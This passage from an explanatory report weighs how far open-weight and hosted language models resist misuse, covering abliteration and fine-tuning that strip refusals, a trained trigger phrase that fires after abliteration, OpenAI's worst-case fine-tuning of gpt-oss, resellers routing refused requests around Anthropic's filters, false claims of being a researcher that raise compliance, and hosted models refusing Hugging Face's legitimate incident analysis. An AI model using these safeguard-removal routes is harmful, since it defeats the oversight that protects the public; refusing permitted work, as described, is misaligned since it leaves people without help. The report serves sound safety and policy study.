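He tested whether a model can be trained to behave differently after abliteration, using a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. After training under the simulated attack, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its replies in its normal state and in 99.98% after a real abliteration. When he trained the phrase in the ordinary way, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before abliteration and 0.14% after, so the simulation does tie the behavior to the attack.

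For the main test, he trained eight models from five families and then ran a new attack on each. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. In those seven, an automated judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests. Undefended models also made serious errors under the same attack, but their rates were 27 to 84 percentage points lower.

A person who cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones gains little from such a model, particularly if every attempt takes weeks and expensive materials. But they can recover some of the correct information by comparing many answers to the same request. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure from the defended Qwen3-14B for 8.3% of requests, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. An attacker who could check each element of an answer would have obtained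 a correct procedure from Qwen3-14B for 41.7% of requests.

The defence assumes the model is the attacker's only source of hazardous information and that no undefended copy is public. It therefore suits a first release, and a developer cannot add it to a model people have already downloaded. It doesn't help against someone who gets past the refusals with a clever prompt rather than by changing the weights. The false answers could also be dangerous, because a faulty chemical procedure may injure the person who follows it or their neighbours. Russinovich says safe use would require closer control over the content of the false answers than he has established.

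### What a higher cost would buy

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the most a defence can do is make the attack sufficiently burdensome. Defenders of this work reply that most security, such as a door lock, only delays attackers and is still worth having. They argue that a safeguard that takes thousands of steps to remove will stop some people who would get past one that takes five.

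The weakness of this reply is that each training step costs so little. Casper and colleagues estimate, cautiously, that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In 2023, five updates were enough to remove about half of the refusals from Llama-2-7b-Chat. A defence that required 5,000 updates would have made the attack a thousand times longer, but a determined person could still pay for it out of pocket. The attacker also pays only once, and can then give the altered weights to people who could not have carried out the attack.

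The estimate is not tied to a particular model size. The computation for each training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so the same attack on a model a hundred times larger might cost thousands of dollars and would need much more equipment. That would deter a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group or a government.

A developer has to weigh the added cost to attackers against the defence's effect on other users. TAR lowered scores on ordinary subjects by about 10 points in its creators' tests, and MMLU scores by 20 points in the test by Kuo's group. Every honest user would get the weaker model, and many would choose a competitor's instead. If the defence adds only tens of dollars to an attacker's costs, it isn't worth that loss. A defence with fewer side effects would be easier to justify, especially if it also preserved a model's refusals when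 a hospital or school fine-tunes it for its own purposes, with no intention of removing them.

The argument for making tampering harder is stronger when the added difficulty is something other than computing. To restore what a filter removed, an attacker needs a large amount of accurate text on a dangerous subject and a way to judge whether the retrained model has learned it correctly. False answers also force an attacker to spend time and expertise checking them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether having to obtain training data would hinder attackers much. It would probably matter less to a trained biologist, who knows where to look, than to a novice, who has more to gain from the model's help.

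## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets only the knowledge and skill the model already had, which may not be worth much if the model is weak. How much a cheap attack matters therefore depends on what the model can do, which developers have often not tested. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their open-weight models by mid-2025 and found no sign that any of the three had measured dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed.

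### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski and colleagues published the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025 so that developers could make this measurement themselves. Before and after safeguard removal, the software measures how often a model complies with dangerous requests and how accurately it answers the harmless WMDP questions. On WMDP it takes whichever option the model considers most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. It then calculates

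effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the stripped model and the released one. A model that refuses every request scores zero, regardless of its knowledge.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, with or without safeguards. The released models mostly stayed below 0.05 on the combined measure of accuracy and compliance at every size, because the larger ones, though more accurate, also refused reliably. The stripped models' scores rose with size. At a compliance rate of 95%, the highest in the experiment, an accuracy of 55% gives a score of 0.52 and 85% gives 0.81. Someone who tested only the released models would have missed this increase. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

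These products probably understate the growth in knowledge. Guessing would give a score of 25%. The smallest Llama model's score was 40% of the way from there to a perfect score, and the largest model's was 80% of the way.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate the danger. It multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and a model that does well on harmless virology may do worse when asked to plan an attack. The measure may also understate the danger, because the toolkit mainly tests what a model can already do, and an attacker with enough money could train the model to do more.

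### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing its weights in August 2025. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but left it out of the test because the model was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

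OpenAI calls that level "High". In biology, it means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. It had placed o3, a slightly older hosted model, below High, which made o3 a useful comparison for gpt-oss.

The researchers first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero and general ability held up. The researchers then trained the model to be more skilled. In biology, it practised using a web browser while reasoning and worked through specialist problems from public and internal collections. Early experiments had shown that it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built extra training material for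 that.

Four tests measured what the resulting model could do, and each has a score from scientists for comparison. The table combines data from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 |
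| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The first and third rows show two different obstacles. On the long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and it outscored the experts after the training. On ProtocolQA, the model lacked the skill, and it still scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

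SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, helped run four further tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. It used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges held back from training, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error. According to the model card, its score was 3 percentage points below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without help.

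Removing refusals did not help here because the released model had never refused these exercises. The browser seldom helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, using tools poorly or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model at length in these general skills, so a little more hacking practice made no great difference. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but somebody attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before reaching that number.

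OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. Both findings supported the decision to publish the weights, but they describe the models of August 2025, and a developer with a stronger model would have to repeat the evaluation.

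### The assumed attacker and the reviewers' objections

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. Lermen and colleagues needed less than $200 for their refusal experiments. Wallace's team also used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most criminals could manage.

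They assumed that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, put the cost of computing for gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, so an attacker with a budget in the millions would mainly lack data and know-how.

In other ways the test may have been too mild. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that its training data were limited and its tools simple. They also suggest that further pretraining on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model more than reinforcement learning did.

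OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method. One was METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and only partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them.

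This omission matters because the result was close. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert scores on all but one of OpenAI's four biology tests, ProtocolQA. Much of the case for placing a model below High therefore depended on that test, and outsiders cannot tell what score on it would have stopped the release. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information, and added TroubleshootingBench, which o3 also failed.

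The review was also narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI's scenario also excluded a case that METR describes, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Criminals could use those weights without a large budget of their own.

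Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was right to test a fine-tuned version and to set both an absolute limit and a relative one. He also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated roughly a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been High after all. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance, but Mowshowitz disagreed, partly because rival developers could learn from the model. He objected that the relative limit let OpenAI release a model somewhat better than the existing ones because it was not *much* better, and that the next developer could do the same.

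### Marginal risk

The relative limit applies the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed marginal risk as the proper measure for open-weight releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For example, a model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine would help just as much. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

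*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework for assessing the risk of releasing a model's weights. An analyst first specifies the threat, then describes the existing risk without open models, and then the existing defences. Next, the analyst gives evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add and assesses how hard it would be to defend against. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

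The biological threat from gpt-oss is that a novice who wants to produce a known agent could obtain a version of the model that someone more skilled has retrained. Without gpt-oss, this novice would still have textbooks, search engines and the open-weight models already in circulation. Existing defences include the difficulty of obtaining materials and learning laboratory work. The evidence on added risk is gpt-oss's test scores, which are close to those of its open-weight rivals on three tests and higher on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so any new defence would have to come from outside the model, for instance from suppliers who check their customers.

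Wallace and colleagues give a good deal of evidence on the threat, the added risk and the uncertainties, but much less on existing defences. They describe the existing risk mostly in terms of other AI models, and do not compare their model with a novice who has only a search engine. Their results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of other open-weight models, but do not show how much risk open-weight models add as a group.

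The comparison with rival models is also biased against OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenAI's own model, and the rivals might have scored higher after similar treatment, so the true difference could be smaller than the table suggests. They also admit that they counted only test scores, and models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally useful to a criminal. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end GPU, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs much more equipment.

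The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the release date, because it is measured against the models already available. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing and were good enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance, so releasing the same weights a few weeks earlier would have carried a larger marginal risk.

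Mowshowitz's objection could prove right if, for example, ten developers in turn each published a model that scored 3 points higher than the best one available. Each could truthfully say that its release added little, but the tenth model would score 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. That would stop the increase if every developer observed the same limit. If only some do, the others will keep raising the baseline against which everyone measures marginal risk.

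### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The baseline has been rising quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are consistent with Bengio and colleagues' "less than a year" and rule out much of that range.

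A lag of this size limits what a hosted developer can achieve by restricting a dangerous ability. An open-weight model should have a similar ability four to seven months after it first appears in a hosted model, and removing the open-weight model's refusals adds very little to the wait. Anthropic's verification programme, for example, reserves less restricted security work on several Claude models for approved organisations. For a model released in September 2026, rules like these would keep comparable help from everyone else until some time between January and April 2027. For the older models in the programme, part of that period has already passed.

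If open-weight models trailed ChatGPT Agent by four to seven months, the same calculation implies that they reached its level in biology between November 2025 and February 2026. This projection uses lags measured later and on other kinds of task, so it doesn't establish that any open-weight model has reached High. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

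A delay of a few months can still be valuable. In cybersecurity, approved defenders can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Many software repairs take days or weeks. Protection against a biological threat may require new vaccines, stockpiles or rules for suppliers, and four months is short for any of these. So delay probably improves safety more in cybersecurity, at least where the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs.

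These estimates are averages over particular tests, and the lag for one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. An open-weight developer that filters its training data well might fall further behind in biology than in mathematics. The lag would grow if the developers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing them. If a developer of hosted models keeps a strong model to itself for several months, the lag is also longer than a comparison of released models would show.

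### From test scores to actual harm

Even with its refusals removed, a model that scores well on tests may not enable someone to complete a crime. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used were harmless stand-ins for steps that a real attacker might find difficult. Gpt-oss accepts only text, so a user cannot show it a photograph of a failed experiment, and no score on a written test shows that a novice could carry out the work by hand. Capture-the-flag challenges have a known solution, while a real network may have no usable flaw and often has people monitoring it.

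Wallace and colleagues argue that passing their cyber exercises would not prove that a model has High capability, but that failing them strongly suggests it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own. The inference from failure holds only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, and it is no longer useful once models pass. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on high-school-level challenges in 2025 because they had become too easy to reveal much about risk.

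Trials with people would give more direct evidence. Researchers could randomly assign novices to work with or without a model, give them a harmless laboratory task about as hard as the harmful one, and count how many finish. The model would need to be a version without refusals, since otherwise the trial would partly measure how often it refused. Such trials are expensive and slow, and very few have used current models. If a trial takes six months, open-weight developers may have matched the tested model before the results appear.

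## Modified models in circulation and misuse seen on hosted services

Removing a model's safeguards no longer requires a research group. In May 2026, the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the FT report. The tool automates abliteration, and the altered Llama answered questions about poisons that the original had declined. In tests with the security company Alice, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

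### Tests of modified models in 2026

The Financial Times gave examples but no success rate. Alice had published figures a month earlier in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), which describes using the same tool on six models and sending each one 110 dangerous requests before and after the modification. The original models consistently refused, while the modified ones complied with 96% to 100% of the requests.

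Orr, a co-founder of Alice, concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training does not affect how well it resists abliteration. Six models are too few to establish that, and the figures cover only how often each model complied afterward, not whether some models' safety training took more work to remove. Alice sells safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, its result agrees with Microsoft's experiments on 15 models.

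In October, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a much larger test of 134 models, using 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice and only two provisionally passed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports instead that three in five failed, which matches the 81 that gave a complete answer. Under the test's strict standard, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, even if it refused the other 626 requests, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

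Open-weight models scored about as well as hosted ones in this test, but all 13 abliterated models failed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as Meta released it and about 3 after abliteration. So release mode made little difference to how unmodified models responded to typed requests.

The test also found a weakness that does not depend on access to the weights. The models gave a usable answer in just under 2% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher, though they could not check either claim.

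Tech Against Terrorism found abliterated versions of popular open-weight models, modified to remove refusals, online within three days of release, and copies advertised as an abliterated Alibaba model within one day. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A model developer that relies on refusals therefore gains very little time to prepare other defences.

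Tech Against Terrorism, like the laboratory researchers, measured whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

### How many modified models there are

The tool's developer also told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. An NPR report carried by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a slightly higher figure for July, and Tech Against Terrorism's figure for September is several times higher.

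| Where the figure appears | Date of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool since 2025, by its developer's own count | more than 3,500 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Hugging Face models tagged as abliterated, as uncensored or with the tool's name | more than 6,500 |
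| CBS News | late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | more than 29,000 |

The counts differ mostly because they include different things. The lowest covers models made with a single tool, while NPR's covers models made using one technique, with any tool. Stokel-Walker's adds models with other tags. The highest covers anything advertised as lacking safeguards, which would include models fine-tuned to stop refusing as well as abliterated ones. It is also a count of repositories, the folders in which users share files, and a single modified model can fill several if people upload it in different formats or compressed sizes.

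The four figures overlap, so adding them would count many models more than once. The rise from 6,000 to 29,000 between May and September does not measure growth. NPR's comparison with 2024 is better evidence, because it counts abliterated models on one site at two dates. It shows a tenfold increase.

All of these counts depend on how uploaders label their models. An uploader can call a model uncensored when it still refuses many requests, or give an ordinary name to a model whose safety training has been removed. The counts also exclude copies on private computers or other websites.

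The download figure is even harder to interpret. Thirteen million downloads of 3,500 models is an average of about 3,700 each, but a few popular models could account for most of the total. One person may download several models, or the same model several times, and automated systems download files too. The number of people who use stripped models could therefore be far below 13 million. Downloads from any one site could also undercount users, since people can pass copies on.

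### Who else can offer the model

In September 2026, a company launched a paid service that runs open-weight models with their safeguards removed. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, customers can use a modified version of GLM-5.3, among other models, through a web browser or an API. They don't need to remove the safeguards themselves or own a computer powerful enough to run the model.

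The company says its service is for security work, such as simulating attackers, and one of its founders wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible". It offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions. The company was working on measures to prevent violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

GLM-5.3's developer published the weights, and another company now offers a modified version as a hosted model, so the original release mode no longer determines how people get the model. The hosting company could apply the same controls as any other host, but it decides whether to do so, and the original developer has no technical means of overruling it.

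Hugging Face, a website for sharing model files, prohibits uploads of illegal content and sexual material involving minors, according to the policy-summary site ConductAtlas. Users must take steps to reduce the risk before sharing anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can also remove or restrict models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this sets out no criteria or procedure.

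Hugging Face doesn't take down a model merely because it no longer refuses harmful requests. Yacine Jernite, who leads its work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates continually, but that research shows "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. The company may therefore give more weight to an uploader's stated purpose than to what the model can do, though one removal is weak evidence. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says users have reportedly uploaded harmful models despite the company's policy of removing those that break its rules.

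Tech Against Terrorism wants sites to keep modified models that fail an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and to require anyone who downloads them to verify their identity. Jernite objects that some of the organization's proposals are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. As with takedowns, hiding stripped models would mostly affect casual users, since anyone else can make a new copy with the removal tool in a few minutes. GitHub, which hosts the tool, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

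### Misuse that Anthropic found

People also misuse hosted models, and the models' developers can sometimes describe how. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. It also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company.

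The people involved in these five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended to build a weapon or cause other harm. Much of the research could have led to a vaccine or a drug as well as to something dangerous. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute to alter traits of the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The filter had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found a reseller platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which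 keeps no record of conversations. It sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude.

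Filters worked better in the second case. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, but the filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The company was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check its estimate.

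The filters did not stop the other three projects. In one, a customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two projects involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds. It banned their accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, which gave clearer grounds for action than the biology did.

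Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who oversaw biological defence programmes, similarly called for restricting such models to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

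Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples, so they don't show how common such use is. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so that figure is not a count of misuse either.

Other kinds of misuse are hard to recognise from a single conversation. A company in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only in the operation as a whole. A host has to compare accounts and conversations to notice this kind of fraud, which is harder when it has agreed in a customer's contract to keep no records.

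A hosted model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and of training its Qwen models on such material. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. If the new model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can use some of the hosted model's abilities, and Anthropic cannot ban those users.

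### Why recorded incidents cannot rank the release modes

Anthropic could investigate these cases because the requests passed through its servers. A downloaded model can work without an internet connection, and its developer receives no record of what people ask. The evidence about misuse of models with their safety training removed is therefore mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

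The number of known incidents depends on two things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody detects and reports

Suppose there are 50 recorded incidents on hosted services and one with a downloaded model. If hosts detect half of all misuse and outsiders detect one in a thousand cases on private computers, the true numbers are 100 hosted incidents and 1,000 with downloaded models. If outsiders also detect half, the true numbers are 100 and 2. The records fit both cases, and nobody knows the detection rate for either release mode. The lack of recorded terrorist use is therefore weak evidence that such use is rare and no evidence that it is common.

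Better safeguards on a hosted model can make the bias worse. The reseller platform in the first biological case passed refused requests to other models, where Anthropic could no longer track them. If the platform had instead sent those requests to a model with its safety training removed, running on its own computers, no AI company would have seen them. Anthropic's records would then show less misuse, even though the total had not changed.

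Two of Anthropic's other cases involve models on private computers, but Anthropic learned of them only because the people involved also used Claude. In one, someone who was probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the system. In the other, a military researcher in China connected software for choosing air-defence targets to a model on an internal network. Anthropic does not say that any of these local models had had its safety training removed.

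### Legitimate uses and the Hugging Face attack

People can download a model stripped of its safety training without misusing it. Security workers need to reproduce what attackers do, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Some security firms value stripped models for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Other users are tired of models that refuse innocent questions. Some, including the developer of the removal tool, object to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss.

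After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to use a language model to analyse the records of the attack, which meant submitting many real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that hosted models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and with the help of AI finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

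Jernite cites this episode in arguing that a model without refusals can be useful. But Hugging Face appears to have used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, not a copy with its refusals removed, so the case supports publishing weights more directly than it supports removing refusals. A verification programme like Anthropic's might have met the same need if Hugging Face had gained approval before the attack. But running the model on its own servers also kept the attack data and the credentials it referenced inside the company, which no such programme offers.

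## The argument that access decides misuse robustness

Many of the results so far suggest that a model's resistance to misuse depends much more on who can access its weights than on how its developer trained it.

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply.
2. This has held for the methods of refusal training that researchers have tested.
3. A developer that hosts a model can add protections outside the weights, such as filters, monitoring and bans, and users cannot remove these.
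4. Misuse robustness therefore follows from the release mode and not from the training method.

The argument that access decides misuse robustness goes back to a 2022 proposal about how developers should let people use their models. Most of the evidence for it came later, including the 2023 fine-tuning experiments that showed how little it costs to undo refusals.

### Structured access

In the early 2020s, developers who worried about misuse mostly discussed which of the model, the code and the research paper to publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this question was too narrow. A file of weights is both information that people can copy and pass on and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to alter or rebuild it. Some laboratories already work this way when they print DNA to order. They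 send the customer the DNA but keep the machine, and can screen each order.

Shevlane divides the developer's controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Some are part of the software, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

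Software controls on how a model is used are worth little if users can freely modify the model. Shevlane imagines a developer that builds a safe system and then publishes everything, including the weights. Users can then retrain the model to do what the developer had prevented. He concludes that work on safe systems loses much of its value if developers share them in a way that lets others remove the safety features.

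Publishing only part of a system doesn't solve this, because no partial amount of technical knowledge is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot model that often produced offensive text, but held back the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, which then gave them full use of it.

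Shevlane allowed that factors other than access could matter. He described three methods from the research of the time for making models resist tampering even when they run on the user's own machine. One compressed the model into a simpler form that was harder to fine-tune, another made it extremely sensitive to any change in its weights, and the third made it work properly only with a secret key. He called protecting such models "an uphill struggle", but did not call it impossible. He also mentioned training a model so that it never learns a dangerous ability.

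The cheap attacks of 2023 made misuse look much harder to prevent. Toh and Jain cite them to argue that a developer who publishes a leading model's weights gives up all control over it after release.

Results from the same year suggested that hosting protects against misuse less than the argument requires. Shevlane had expected OpenAI to let customers fine-tune GPT-3 without giving them the weights, and to vet each modification. OpenAI did open such a service for later models, and both Qi's and Zhan's groups used it to remove refusals. A host that lets customers change the weights gives up some control over modification, even if it keeps the files.

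### One thousand would-be misusers

An example with invented numbers shows why the two release modes differ even when no safeguard is perfect. Suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful answer from a hosted model. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. After a failed attempt the host bans the person half of the time, and a banned person cannot come back. Everyone else tries again. If a is the chance that an attempt succeeds and b is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban, the share of people who eventually succeed is

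a / [a + (1 − a) × b] = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

About 182 of the 1,000 people get their answer. If each person's project needed three answers, only about six would get all three.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights instead. One person spends $200 to remove the refusals and uploads the result. If 900 of the 1,000 find the copy and have a machine that can run it, they get as many answers as they like. The removal costs 22 cents per user. If it cost $20,000, that would be $22 per user, and 900 people would still get help, provided somebody was willing to pay.

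A hosted safeguard therefore has to hold against each person separately, while one in published weights has to hold against everybody at once. Let q be the chance that any one of the 1,000 is both able and willing to strip the model and share it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is over 99.99% if q is 1 in 100, 63% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 1% if it is 1 in 100,000. A tamper-resistant safeguard would have to discourage nearly everyone before it protected anyone. The calculation also flatters the safeguard, because it counts only people with harmful aims. Many of those who strip models and upload them are hobbyists, security workers or people who object to refusals on principle.

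The result for the hosted model depends heavily on what the host does.

| Version of the example | People who get harmful help, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Hosted, as above | 182 |
| Hosted, with better refusal training (5% success per attempt) | 95 |
| Hosted, with no bans, if people give up after 20 attempts | 878 |
| Hosted, with a shared trick that works 90% of the time until the host blocks it after two weeks | 211 |
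| Hosted, with the same trick and no response from the host | 947 |
| Open weights, stripped and shared | 900 |
| Open weights with better refusal training, stripped and shared | 900 |
| Hosted, as above, while an equally capable stripped model is available elsewhere | 918 |

(The row with the two-week trick assumes that the 1,000 people arrive evenly over a year.)

Most of the protection comes from the bans, because a filter that stops 90% of attempts achieves little if people can keep trying. The comparison also assumes that each user of the hosted model has to defeat the safeguards personally. But a jailbreak prompt can circulate just as a stripped model can, and a reseller can open the accounts and sell access to dozens of customers, as in the first of Anthropic's biological cases. The host's advantage is that it can end such an arrangement for everyone once it notices. If it never notices,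 the hosted model in this example ends up slightly worse than the open one.

Real people also differ in skill, so the attempts would not be independent. More skilled people would succeed more than 18% of the time, and they may be the ones a developer most wants to stop.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a different premise and reach a conclusion that competes with the argument about access. They argue that a model usually cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because what makes a request harmful lies outside the conversation.

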